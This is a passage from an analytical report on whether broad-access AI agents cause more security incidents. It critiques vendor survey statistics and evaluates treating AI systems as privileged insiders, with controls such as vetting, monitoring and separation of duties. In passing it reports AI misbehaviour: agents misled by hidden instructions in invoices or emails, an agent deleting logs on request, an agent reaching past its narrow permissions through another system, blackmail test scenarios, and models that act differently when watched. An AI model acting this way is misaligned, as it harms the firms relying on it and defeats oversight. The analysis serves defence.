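If the 59 organisations were a random sample of those that follow least privilege, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 9 to 28 per cent. For the over-privileged group, it would be about 69 to 83 per cent. For the ratio between the two rates, which Teleport gives as 4.5, it would be about 2.5 to 8. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but these ranges don't account for any bias in how the research company found its respondents.

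The incident data are a bigger problem, because only 35 per cent of organisations had a confirmed incident, while another 24 per cent suspected one but couldn't prove it. A security manager who already thinks the firm's AI has too much access may be quicker to blame the AI when something breaks.

If all of the roughly 49 organisations with only a suspected incident were in the over-privileged group, counting only confirmed incidents would cut that group's rate from 76 to about 42 per cent, while the least-privilege group's rate would stay at 17 per cent. Confirmed incidents would still be about 2.5 times as common in the over-privileged group, so suspected incidents could account for much of the gap but not all of it.

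In its press release, Teleport (2026) claims that firms with over-privileged AI have "4.5x more security incidents". InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026) repeats the claim. But the survey counted organisations with at least one incident, so a firm with one counts the same as a firm with fifty. The true ratio of incidents could be lower or higher than 4.5. For example, if incidents were independent and every firm in a group had the same average rate, 76 per cent of firms having an incident would imply about 1.43 incidents per firm, and 17 per cent would imply about 0.19, a ratio of nearly eight. The survey also gives no measure of how serious the incidents were, which matters because the worked example predicted that broad access would increase the size of losses much more than their frequency.

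### Other explanations for the gap

Firms that use AI more have more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose every AI deployment has a 9 per cent chance of an incident, whatever access it has. A firm with two deployments then has a 17 per cent chance of at least one incident, and a firm with fifteen has a 76 per cent chance. These figures match Teleport's result, even though access has no effect in this example. But the example requires one firm to have more than seven times as many deployments as the other, which seems too large a difference to be the whole explanation. A smaller difference could still explain part of the gap.

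Firms that restrict their AI's access may also have fewer incidents because they are more careful in general. A firm that has time to trim its AI's permissions probably also installs updates promptly, tests changes before they go live and trains its staff. If its incident rate is low, those habits are part of the reason.

Differences in monitoring could distort the results in either direction, because a firm that records everything its AI does will find incidents that another firm misses. In Teleport's survey, 43 per cent said AI changed their infrastructure at least monthly without human review, and 7 per cent didn't know how often it did. A firm that doesn't know what its AI changes would struggle to count the changes that went wrong.

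The order of events is also unclear, because Teleport questioned each organisation only once. Some firms may have learned from an incident that their AI had too much access. Others may have tightened access after an incident. They would then be counted as least-privilege firms that had an incident, which would make the gap look smaller than it should.

The survey also found that firms confident in their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72 per cent, against 33 per cent for the rest. Confidence itself is unlikely to cause incidents. *2026 Research*, a post on Teleport's blog (Pitts, 2026), suggests that confident firms are more likely to have deployed complex agents that they haven't yet secured. Teleport also explains the high incident rates in financial services (84 per cent) and software (79 per cent) by suggesting that these industries are probably further ahead in adopting AI. Both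 explanations are sensible, but Teleport doesn't consider whether heavier use might also explain the gap between its access groups.

In Teleport's favour, neither confidence nor industry can explain the gap by itself. If incidents depended only on confidence, any group of firms would have an incident rate between 33 and 72 per cent, apart from chance. The least-privilege group's rate was 17 per cent, well below that range and also below the lowest industry rate, 36 per cent. The number of deployments might explain the gap, but Teleport doesn't report that number.

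### A second survey with a similar gap

Netwrix (2026) found nearly the same ratio in a much larger survey of 1,889 organisations. Of the organisations where AI had significantly increased the number of identities that needed access, 43 per cent had suffered a breach in the previous twelve months, compared with 11 per cent of those where AI had not materially changed access.

Netwrix says the gap persisted even among organisations that were ahead on core security practices, which suggests that more careful firms don't explain the whole difference. It doesn't rule out heavier AI use as an explanation, because a firm whose AI has created many new identities uses a lot of AI almost by definition. The survey also measured how many identities AI had added, not how much each one could reach. A firm could have 500 agents with one permission each. Netwrix, like Teleport, sells products for managing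 identities.

The absolute rates in such surveys are less reliable than the comparisons within them. Sophos' *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of its 5,000 respondents' organisations had suffered an identity-related breach in a year. In Netwrix's survey, the rate for breaches of all kinds was no more than 40 per cent for any size of organisation. Identity-related breaches can't be more common than all breaches, so the difference must come from how the two companies asked the question and whom they asked.

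### Why "92 per cent lacked controls" proves little

IBM's annual study of data breaches is probably the most widely quoted source on this subject. IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed the latest edition, for which the Ponemon Institute, a research company, studied 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. About 21 per cent of them reported an attack on an AI model or application. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) states that 92 per cent of those attacked in this way lacked proper access controls on their AI. A year earlier, the two figures were 13 and 97 per cent (IBM, 2025).

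The 92 per cent figure covers only firms that had a breach, so it is weak evidence that access controls prevent breaches unless we also know what share of other firms lacked them. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI, 920 of them lack access controls, and 5 per cent of firms have an AI-related breach whether or not they have controls. Of the 50 firms breached, 46 would lack controls, which is 92 per cent, even though the controls made no difference.

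Statisticians call the missing figure the base rate. If a is the share of all firms that lack controls and b is the share of breached firms that lack them, then:

risk without controls ÷ risk with controls = [b ÷ (1 − b)] ÷ [a ÷ (1 − a)]

With b fixed at 92 per cent, the result depends entirely on a:

| Share of all firms lacking controls | Risk without controls, compared with risk with them |
|---|---|
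| 60% | 7.7 times as high |
| 80% | 2.9 times as high |
| 92% | The same |
| 97% | About a third as high |

IBM provides part of a base rate. Of the organisations it studied, 40 per cent used access controls on AI models and data, so 60 per cent did not. If we take these figures at face value, IBM's result belongs in the top row of the table, which would be an even stronger association than Teleport's.

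This comparison has several weaknesses. All 602 organisations had suffered a breach of some kind, so the sample excludes firms whose controls helped them avoid one. Radiant Logic, a vendor, nevertheless applies the 40 per cent figure to the whole market. The two figures may also use different standards. If half the firms that used access controls had controls too weak to count as "proper", the share lacking proper controls would be 80 per cent and the ratio would fall to 2.9. A firm whose AI has just been attacked is also more likely to judge its controls inadequate.

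ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) adds that the researchers chose their sample by judgement, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. They thought the sample favoured organisations with more mature security programmes.

Even a perfect base rate would not directly show whether organisations that give AI more access report more incidents. ComplexDiscovery explains that IBM's "access controls" include role-based access to the models and multifactor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity. These controls limit who can use the AI system, not what the system can reach, so a firm could protect its assistant's login very well and still connect the assistant to every file it owns.

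### Are the incidents more expensive?

IBM's study also measures cost, which Teleport and Netwrix's comparisons leave out. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) reports that breaches involving AI cost an average of $5.33m, about 13 per cent more than the $4.70m average for those without AI. It is unclear which breaches these averages cover. If 21 per cent of breaches averaged $5.33m and the rest averaged $4.70m, the overall average would be about $4.83m, but IBM gives $4.99m, so the comparison probably uses some other grouping.

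According to Radiant Logic, IBM's study associated excessive privileges and poor role management with an extra $177,313 per breach, or about 3.6 per cent of the average cost. This figure covers breaches of all kinds. The study also looked at each factor in isolation, so it can't separate the effect of excessive privileges from that of other weaknesses at the same firms.

The type of incident closest to a stolen connector also cost relatively little. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a later version of ComplexDiscovery's analysis, reports that compromised applications, programming interfaces and plug-ins made up 27 per cent of AI incidents and cost an average of $4.37m, less than the average breach. Prompt injection cost $5.89m.

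These averages don't support the idea that broad access makes incidents far more expensive, but they are a poor test of it. IBM did not sort the incidents by how much each AI system could reach. Disasters are also rare in the worked example, so a small sample can easily miss them. If 27 per cent of the roughly 126 organisations with AI incidents had a compromised connection, there were about 34 such cases. If one such case in a hundred were catastrophic, a sample of 34 would have only a 29 per cent chance of including one.

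### AI that nobody approved

Many reported incidents involve shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval or knowledge. ComplexDiscovery reports that 43 per cent of the organisations in IBM's 2026 study had a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20 per cent in the previous year's study. Cybersecurity Dive (2026), however, describes the 43 per cent as a share of security incidents rather than of organisations. About half of the shadow AI incidents led to lost or compromised data, and about a fifth led to a fine.

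Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39m, up from $4.63m. The average for all breaches also rose, from $4.44m to $4.99m, so shadow AI breaches went from costing about 4 per cent more than the average to about 8 per cent more. IBM studied a different set of organisations each year, which may explain some of these changes.

Verizon, the American telecommunications company, measures AI use as well as incidents in its annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the share of employees using generative AI on corporate devices rose from 15 to 45 per cent in a year. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the 45 per cent as employees using unapproved "shadow AI". But the report, as quoted by Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), counts regular users of AI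 whether "authorized or not". It also reports that 67 per cent of users reach AI services through accounts that don't belong to their employer. If that applies to the 45 per cent, about 30 per cent of employees use AI through such accounts. Some of them may not be breaking a rule, since their employers may allow personal accounts.

Verizon also found that shadow AI had become the third most common non-malicious insider action it detected, with its share of such actions up fourfold in a year. Much of that rise may reflect heavier use. If three times as many employees use AI, one would expect roughly three times as many mistakes with it. A fourfold rise would then mean about a third more mistakes per user, assuming that other kinds of mistake stayed about as common.

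Shadow AI incidents are weak evidence about broad access. An employee who pastes source code into a personal chatbot account exposes only that code, because the chatbot isn't connected to the firm's systems. These incidents show that a firm can lose data through an AI system that has almost no access. They could strengthen the case for an approved assistant with broader access, if that assistant gave staff less reason to use their own accounts.

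### A study that could settle the matter

A larger survey of opinion would not help much, because it would still measure worry rather than incidents. Thales (2026), which sells cybersecurity products, commissioned a survey of 3,120 security and IT professionals, fifteen times as many as Teleport's. *AI emerges as the leading global data security threat* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 61 per cent named AI as their top data security threat and that 70 per cent cited the speed of its development as the main AI security risk. People can worry about something long before it causes an incident, or because they have read other surveys. Thales itself notes that the study "makes no causal claims".

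A better study would count AI deployments instead of organisations, and would include those that never had an incident. Researchers would take each system's scope of access from its permission settings instead of asking a manager whether the access seemed excessive. They would record how many data stores the system can read, how many it can change, whether it reads text from outsiders and whether it can send data out. They would also record how long the system had been running and how heavily people used it, since longer or heavier use gives a system more chances to fail.

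The researchers would then follow the deployments over time, using a single definition of an incident, fixed in advance. They would record how many stores each incident affected, how many records it exposed or destroyed and how much recovery cost. They would measure frequency as the number of incidents per deployment per year, and severity as the loss per incident. Reporting the two separately would show whether broad access makes incidents more common, more harmful or both. The researchers would also need to check how well each firm monitors its AI, perhaps by staging a few harmless incidents and counting how many the firm notices.

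Such a study would still have to account for careful firms that restrict access and also take other precautions. Comparing deployments within the same firm would remove much of this problem. A company that plans to connect its assistant to more systems over a year could choose at random which departments get the wider access first. The departments would share a security team, a supplier and general habits, so a difference in incidents would be much easier to attribute to access.

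The main obstacle to answering this question is sample size. Suppose narrow systems have a 1 per cent yearly chance of a serious incident and broad ones have a 2 per cent chance. A study would need to follow about 2,300 systems of each kind for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Rare disasters are even harder to study. If a broad system has a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing everything it can reach, researchers would have to follow about 300 of them for a year to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one such loss. Few companies run that many, so they would have to pool their records, perhaps through an insurer that already collects details of their losses.

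A firm can learn something about severity much sooner by testing its own system. It could place harmless fake records in each of its data stores, give testers control of one user's session with the assistant, and count how many records they retrieve. The test would show how much data an attacker could take in one successful attack, but not how likely an attack is.

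## Why treat such a system as a highly privileged insider?

A firm cannot yet learn from surveys how much risk each extra permission adds, but it still has to decide how to control the AI system it has connected. One proposal is to treat the system like a network administrator or a finance director, someone who needs wide access to do the job and could do great harm with it. This makes sense if the controls used on trusted people also work on AI systems. Some of these controls work better on software than on people, while others lose most of their value.

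### From "person" to "entity"

The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 cases of harm by insiders that CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected. It defines an insider as someone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's critical assets. The threat is that this person will use the access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could harm the organisation. The definition therefore covers a clerk who emails the payroll to the wrong address and a former employee whose password still works.

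In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) argue that their definition of a human insider also works for AI. Martin used to run the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer researches AI and security at the Alan Turing Institute. They define a human insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways", and replace "person" with "entity" to cover AI. An organisation trusts people by giving them access to things it values, and an insider betrays that trust by exploiting the access or intending to.

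The word "betrays" is hard to apply to an AI system because betrayal normally involves a choice, and Martin and Mercer doubt that language models intend to deceive anyone. They therefore treat intention as a matter of degree. In their scheme, insiders also differ in how far an outsider directs them, how well they hide, when they turn harmful and how much access they have. An assistant that follows instructions hidden in an email would count as an unwitting insider under outside influence, much like an employee taken in by a fraudster.

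CERT's definition is easier to extend because it requires only access and the potential for harm. But replacing "individual" with "entity" would also make it cover the firm's backup software, which can read every file and could destroy many of them if it malfunctioned. Treating an AI system as an insider therefore requires a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary software.

Official definitions mostly don't treat AI systems as insiders. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, found that most of the US government's insider-risk policies refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes built on them may not cover AI models. CISA's recent guide to insider threats discusses outsiders using AI to deceive staff but, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, not the risk from an organisation's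 own AI systems.

### Testing the argument

The argument for the comparison has four premises:

1. The system has legitimate access to valuable assets.
2. Harm done through that access looks like normal work.
3. Nobody can fully predict the system's behaviour before deploying it.
4. Outsiders can manipulate the system, and it can also act wrongly without them.

Organisations built insider programmes to control people with these features, so the same programmes are a sensible place to start with an AI system that shares them.

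A broad-access system has legitimate access by definition. Martin and Mercer expect AI systems to have access to far more information than the average employee, because organisations deploy them to process large volumes of data. Access also tends to grow. Employees often keep their old permissions when they change jobs, which security teams call privilege creep. Martin and Mercer suggest that an AI system might gain more access by telling a manager that it cannot finish its work otherwise. The manager may have no easy way to check this claim, and granting even an honest request would widen the system's access.

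Human cases offer good support for the claim that harm looks like normal work. Gardner and colleagues describe a financial analyst who came in every Sunday and copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records to a flash drive, taking more than two million over two years. His employer noticed the Sunday visits but thought he was hardworking.

An attacker who misuses an AI system's access can be similarly hard to detect. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from its "Five Eyes" partners (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), describes a hypothetical procurement agent with access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent doing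 things it is allowed to do. Destruction is harder to hide than theft or fraud, however. When Replit's agent deleted a live database, the user could tell something was wrong without a monitoring system.

Unpredictability most clearly separates an AI system from backup software, which does the same job every day. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that an agent can take different actions in response to the same prompt, because of randomness in the model or differences in the surrounding text.

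*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no test before deployment can detect an "agentic insider threat". This is true only because the survey defines such a threat as an agent that behaves correctly in tests and misbehaves afterwards. We can't infer from this definition how common such agents are, and tests do catch many other faults, such as a tendency to choose tools more powerful than the task requires. To justify treating a broad-access assistant as a highly privileged insider, it is enough that the assistant will meet situations the tests did not cover.

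The first half of the last premise has more evidence than the second. EchoLeak and the adaptive attacks on published defences show that outsiders can manipulate these systems. Ordinary mistakes are also well documented. The evidence that models might deliberately harm their owners comes mainly from contrived tests such as Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, though they acknowledge the limits of such tests. Instructions in white text on a white web page can redirect a model but not a person, and a model has no debts for a foreign spy to exploit. These differences affect which controls will work, so a firm has to examine them one by one.

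The comparison can also expose gaps in a firm's planning. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) checked the safety case for "RobotCorp", a research exercise, against British government guidance on human insiders. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one had considered sabotage by the AI, but not that the AI might help a malicious employee or open the company's systems to an outsider. The paper notes that the risks of a scheming AI may not materialise if the AI has no motivation, but the two missing risks could arise even then.

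### Who holds this view?

Many of the people who call AI agents insiders sell protection against them. Wendi Whitmore, the security chief of Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, described agents as a significant insider threat in an interview summarised in Today's General Counsel's *AI Agents Are an Emerging Insider Risk Companies Can't Ignore* (2026). *Modernizing the CERT Insider Threat Framework for the Agentic Enterprise*, a white paper from Exabeam, another security vendor, extends CERT's approach to AI agents.

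Mrityunjay Gautam, the security chief of the grocery delivery company Instacart, is a customer for such products rather than a seller. He wants firms to treat agents as "thinking entities" that could become insider threats. But his remarks appear in Rasmussen (2026), *AI agents are the new insider threat*, which the single sign-on vendor Okta published. Similarly, a blog post published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, and sponsored by the training company QA argues that an AI system with excessive permissions and poor oversight can cause a catastrophe without a motive.

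Martin and Mercer's article is peer-reviewed and does not promote a product. The Five Eyes agencies do not sell products either, but their claim is narrower. They warn that an attacker can use a compromised agent "as an insider threat", with its legitimate access providing cover. They also caution that governance designed for people does not always suit autonomous agents.

Some AI developers now plan their internal security assuming that a powerful agent might work against them, as Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports.

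SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* urges firms to treat agents as insiders because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident supports the insider comparison only for OpenAI, which was running the agents, because they were outsiders to Hugging Face.

In the other kind, a human insider uses an AI system as a tool. SC Media's *AI tools pose insider threat risks as integration accelerates* reports a demonstration by the security vendor DTEX in which simple prompts to an AI agent extracted company data after 10 to 30 minutes of preparation. A firm that watched only the AI might miss the person instructing it.

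### How insider measures carry over

Martin and Mercer divide protections against insiders into three groups. Pre-trust measures, such as vetting, apply before the organisation grants access, and in-trust measures, such as monitoring, apply after. Foundations, such as governance and culture, support both. Separation of duties and two-person approval fit best among the foundations because they govern how the whole organisation divides its work.

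These measures are not well proven even for people. Martin and Mercer call personnel security an immature discipline that relies on limited evidence, and RUSI's *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover* describes the field as struggling to do its job. A firm that copies its personnel security programme exactly for an AI system may therefore copy the programme's weaknesses too.

| Measure | Group | What carries over to an AI system | What fails |
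|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Pre-trust | A firm can run thousands of tests before granting access | Results apply to one version, and the model may behave differently when tested |
| Limited and expiring access | In-trust | Software can receive new credentials for each task | An agent can do great harm before a short-lived credential expires |
| Monitoring for unusual behaviour | In-trust | Software can record and compare every action | Working hours and similar clues mean little, and damage may outpace the response |
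| Removal on departure | In-trust | The firm can switch an agent off at once | Nobody may notice that an agent should have left, and copies of its credentials can survive |
| Separation of duties | Foundation | Dividing work among agents is cheap | Copies of one model can fail together |
| Two-person approval | Foundation | A payment or deletion can wait for a second decision | People approve too readily, and a second AI may share the first one's error |

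### Vetting a system that keeps changing

An employer vets a job applicant by checking documents, criminal records and work history. Martin and Mercer see the model card, in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, as a rough equivalent of a CV. Both have the same weakness, because they are usually written by someone who wants the candidate to be hired. An AI system has no criminal record, but Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could keep records of past wrongdoing.

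AI systems can be tested more thoroughly than people. A firm can put a finance agent through 3,000 staged frauds over a weekend, which no employer could do with a prospective accountant. Even a perfect score on 3,000 independent tests, however, would be consistent with a failure rate of about 0.1 per cent, or one failure a day for an agent that handles 1,000 such cases daily. The score would be even weaker evidence if the agent recognised the tests.

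The result also applies only to the system the firm tested. A new employee's character rarely changes overnight, but a supplier can replace the model behind an assistant without changing its name or permissions. The assistant's past record then predicts less, because the new model may fail on cases the old one handled correctly. Martin and Mercer warn that an upgrade may receive less scrutiny than the original system. They also describe "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers gradually alter a system's instructions until its behaviour changes. A firm can rerun its tests after every change to the model, instructions or tools, and hold back the more dangerous permissions until the new version passes.

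Even perfect vetting would leave much of the problem unsolved. Most known human insiders turned harmful after they joined, according to Martin and Mercer. British policing screened more than 307,000 personnel in January 2024, after an officer murdered Sarah Everard. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk* reports Martin's warning about policing that screening alone cannot deal with the complexities of insider risk. An AI system can turn harmful even faster than a person, because reading one malicious email may be enough.

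### Controls while the system has access

Of the safeguards used for human insiders, limited access probably carries over best to AI systems. Gardner and colleagues recommend reviewing people's permissions at least once a year and whenever they change roles. Reviewing an employee's permissions for every task would be impractical, but software can issue an agent a credential for one job and cancel it when the job ends, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends. This prevents old permissions from piling up, but it does less to limit the harm an agent can do quickly. An agent with ten minutes' access to the customer database may be able to copy all of it.

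Monitoring depends on knowing what behaviour is normal. Gardner and colleagues advise firms to record each person's usual hours, files and applications, then investigate departures from the pattern. In one of their cases, a system administrator noticed suspicious network traffic after hours and traced it to a customer service contractor who was copying the company's files. After-hours activity would not stand out for an agent that works all night. The ISACA post points out that security programmes also rely on people being able to explain their actions when questioned, as well as keeping fairly predictable hours. An agent can generate an explanation too, but it may not be true.

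Other clues work better for agents than for people. An invoice agent that has opened only invoices for six months should not suddenly open personnel files, and a firm can check this without intruding on anyone's privacy. A general assistant is harder to monitor because its normal behaviour changes with each user's request. Gardner and colleagues also suggest comparing employees with others in the same job. This method is very well suited to identical agents if one of them has been tampered with, but it can't detect an update that has changed all of them in the same way.

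A firm must also respond faster. If an agent copies 500 records a minute and an analyst takes half an hour to act on an alert, the agent will have copied 15,000 records by then. Software that pauses the agent automatically could reduce that to a few hundred, but it would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Monitoring also requires records that the agent cannot alter. Some insiders in CERT's files changed logs to hide what they had done or to blame someone else. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical case in which an employee asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to delete files, so it destroys the evidence. Storing logs where the agent has no write access prevents this, even if the employee persuades the agent to try.

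### When an agent leaves

Failure to remove all of a person's access can cause harm months after they leave. Gardner and colleagues describe a network engineer at a retail company who created a remote-access token for an employee who did not exist. A month after the company fired him, he used the invented name to persuade the IT department to activate the token. Several months later, he deleted mailboxes and virtual machines. Recovery took 24 hours and cost the company more than $200,000.

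An agent can leave similar traces. Its refresh tokens may still work, as they did for the thieves in the Salesloft Drift case, and other agents it created may still be running. A firm can deal with this by keeping a register of approved agents and refusing any credential that does not belong to an agent on it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running.

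Switching off an agent is much easier than dismissing an employee, because there is no notice period and no laptop to recover, but it is harder to know when to do it. Human resources tells IT to close a person's account when they resign, but nobody may tell IT when a pilot project ends or when the employee who set up an agent moves to another department. A firm can solve this by giving every agent a named owner and an end date, so that its access lapses unless someone renews it.

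### Dividing duties and asking for approval

Separation of duties divides a process so that no one can complete a fraud alone. The two-person rule is a strict form of it, in which a task requires two people. Gardner and colleagues note that small organisations often lack the staff to separate duties. AI agents could help, since a charity with five employees can run one agent that records suppliers and another that pays them.

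Separating duties protects against dishonest people partly because a colleague asked to take part might refuse or report the request. A second agent offers no such protection if whatever misled the first also misleads it. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another, much as human colleagues notice odd behaviour. That is better than using copies of one model, but models from different vendors also share many errors.

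Human approval avoids shared model errors, but Gautam warns that people who receive too many requests approve them without reading them, and eventually tell the agent to stop asking. If an agent makes 200 requests a day, spending two minutes on each would take nearly seven hours. Firms therefore have to save human approval for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are, because an agent that can classify its own request as routine can avoid the check.

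### A finance agent before and after separation

In one of CERT's cases, an executive director used his control of both payments and records to write cheques to himself, enter the names of regular suppliers in the accounts and alter bank statements to match his fake invoices. A court ordered him to repay $400,000 and sent him to prison for more than two years.

Suppose a firm gives an AI agent similar power. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, creates new suppliers and approves payments. Criminals send it 500 forged invoices a year, each for £20,000 and containing hidden instructions to add the sender as a supplier. If 1 per cent of them mislead the agent, the firm pays five and loses £100,000 a year.

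The firm now divides the work so that Agent A can create suppliers and Agent B can approve payments, but neither can do both. The payment system enforces this by rejecting any approval that uses A's credentials. A forged invoice succeeds only if it gets past both agents.

If B's errors were independent of A's and equally rare, only one forged invoice in 10,000 would succeed, and the average loss would fall to £1,000 a year. Suppose instead that B is a copy of A and reads the same invoice. The benefit depends on why A makes mistakes. If every forged invoice has the same 1 per cent chance of misleading the model, because of randomness in its output, a copy protects the firm as well as an independent approver would. But if 1.25 per cent of the forged invoices each have an 80 per cent chance of misleading the model and the rest have none, A is still misled 1 per cent of the time (1.25% × 80%),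 while both agents are misled 0.8 per cent of the time (1.25% × 80% × 80%). The firm then still loses £80,000 a year.

The second pattern is more realistic for an attack, because criminals can practise until their wording works reliably. The figures below, also invented, compare a copy with other approvers.

| Second approver | Share of A's mistakes it also approves | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
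| None: one agent does both jobs | – | £100,000 |
| Copy of the same model, reading the same invoice | 80% | £80,000 |
| Model from another supplier, reading the same invoice | 20% | £20,000 |
| Employee who approves most requests out of habit | 50% | £50,000 |
| Employee who phones the supplier on a number from an earlier contract | 5% | £5,000 |
| Approver whose errors are independent of A's | 1% | £1,000 |

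A careless employee does worse here than a different model, so putting a person in the process does not guarantee safety. The careful employee does well by using information the criminals did not supply.

An AI approver can use independent information too. Suppose B never sees the invoice and receives only the supplier's number, the amount, the order and the warehouse's record of delivery, and A cannot change the last two. The hidden instructions cannot reach B unless A passes them on, which the firm can prevent by accepting only numbers and fixed codes from A. Even a copy of the same model could then catch most of the forgeries, because no order or delivery would match them. The check no longer needs a language model, since a few lines of ordinary software can refuse any payment without a matching order and delivery, whatever the invoice's wording.

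Some legitimate bills, such as a lawyer's fee, have no delivery to match, so a person still has to check those. If the firm receives 50 invoices a day and each phone call takes five minutes, calling about all of them would take more than four hours. Calling only about changed bank details and new suppliers without a matching order might mean three calls a day, which would take 15 minutes.

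## What speaks against the insider comparison, and what would replace it?

The payment system's checks would protect the firm whether it thought of its finance agent as an insider or as a spreadsheet. Critics of the insider view propose treating an AI system as ordinary software, as a reader that nobody should trust, as an extension of its user, or as an outside supplier. Each description leads a firm to different decisions about access and who has to fix what goes wrong.

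### An insider with nothing to lose

Fear of losing their jobs, reputations and freedom helps deter employees from stealing, but an AI system has none of these to lose. Even vendors that promote the insider comparison concede this. The security company Huntress calls agents an insider threat in *AI Agent Security Risks*, but notes that they never worry about being fired. *The New Insider* (Sarig, 2026) lists four assumptions that made human insiders manageable but do not hold for agents, including that insiders face personal consequences.

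The insider comparison also fails on liability. A court can order a dishonest executive to repay what he stole, but an AI agent has no money, so the firm can recover its losses only from a person or a company.

*AI agents are an insider-risk problem, not a perimeter-security one* (2026), by WorkOS, another vendor, accepts the comparison for access but argues that it fails for motive. Insider programmes look for debts, resentment or an approaching resignation, and an agent has none of these. WorkOS cites a Google DeepMind review of about a million coding-agent runs, in which most of the events that DeepMind's monitor flagged came from misunderstanding or overeagerness, not hostile intent. The review is useful evidence about coding agents at one company, but it is little evidence of how often outsiders manipulate assistants that read email from them.

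WorkOS also describes an agent at Anthropic that helped engineers respond to technical faults. It could read logs, post messages and draft reports, but not change live systems. After a model upgrade, it found the cause of a fault before any engineer arrived and asked another AI system to write a repair, which a person reviewed before it went live. The agent was not malicious, but it got around its narrow permissions by asking a system with wider ones, which the paired agents in Parisel's invented firm could also do.

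The motive objection undermines only part of the insider comparison, because CERT's definition also covers unintentional harm. A firm should drop the controls that depend on reading a person's intentions and keep those that limit what the system can do. The objection may also weaken with time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026) says only that most present-day agents "arguably do not have a hidden agenda", and WorkOS notes that DeepMind is already planning for models that can detect when they are being watched.

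### Who takes the blame?

Calling an AI system an employee can also draw attention away from the people who gave it access. The research firm Forrester argues in *The Right Mental Model For Agentic AI* that the label makes agents seem accountable when they are not, and leads firms to manage agents one by one and neglect controls on the whole system. By contrast, Fuller (2026) argues in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* that treating agents more like employees, with defined roles and regular evaluation, makes their contribution easier to understand and encourages staff to use them.

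Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes an experiment in which Emma Wiles, a business professor at Boston University, and her colleagues tested the label. They gave 1,261 managers and executives in finance and human resources 20 minutes to check documents that contained errors. They told some participants that an AI tool had written the documents, others that a human team member named Alex had, and the rest that an AI team member named Alex-3 had.

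Labelling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool made no statistically significant difference overall. But the roughly 23 per cent of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts caught about 16 per cent fewer errors when they believed the author was an AI employee, according to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. They also asked for more reviews by other people and placed less of the responsibility on themselves. One manager told the researchers that when something goes wrong at their firm, people ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake.

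O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, reports an 18 per cent fall in errors caught but doesn't mention that it applied only to this subgroup. The subgroup was probably small. Krass reports 813 reliable responses, so if each came from a different manager, 23 per cent of them would be about 187 people, or roughly 62 for each label. The experiment also tested the word "employee", not "insider". A manager who hears that an agent is a possible threat might check its work more closely. The result is a better argument against giving agents friendly names than against preparing for them to cause harm. It also counts against Fuller's claim about adoption, because the label did not make managers more willing to use AI.

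However, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) suggests that an employee who works with an AI system may be seen as more responsible than is fair when a decision causes harm. Both findings could be true of the same firm. A manager might feel less responsible for an agent's work and check it less carefully, then find that others hold her responsible for the result.

Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is accountable for the agent's actions. A firm can do this whatever it calls its agents. The bank BNY calls its agents "digital employees", but its technology chief says in Fortune (2026) that the bank took the same approach to them as to its other large systems and that accountability "always remains with our people".

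### Treating it as software

In their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems". They use ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same attacks as other programs. The agencies therefore want organisations to manage AI systems within their existing security frameworks instead of creating a separate discipline.

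A firm that takes this view makes the team that tests, updates and monitors its other programs responsible for the AI system. That team might conclude that the firm doesn't need an agent. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. An insider programme starts after someone has decided to trust the agent, and deals with how to supervise it.

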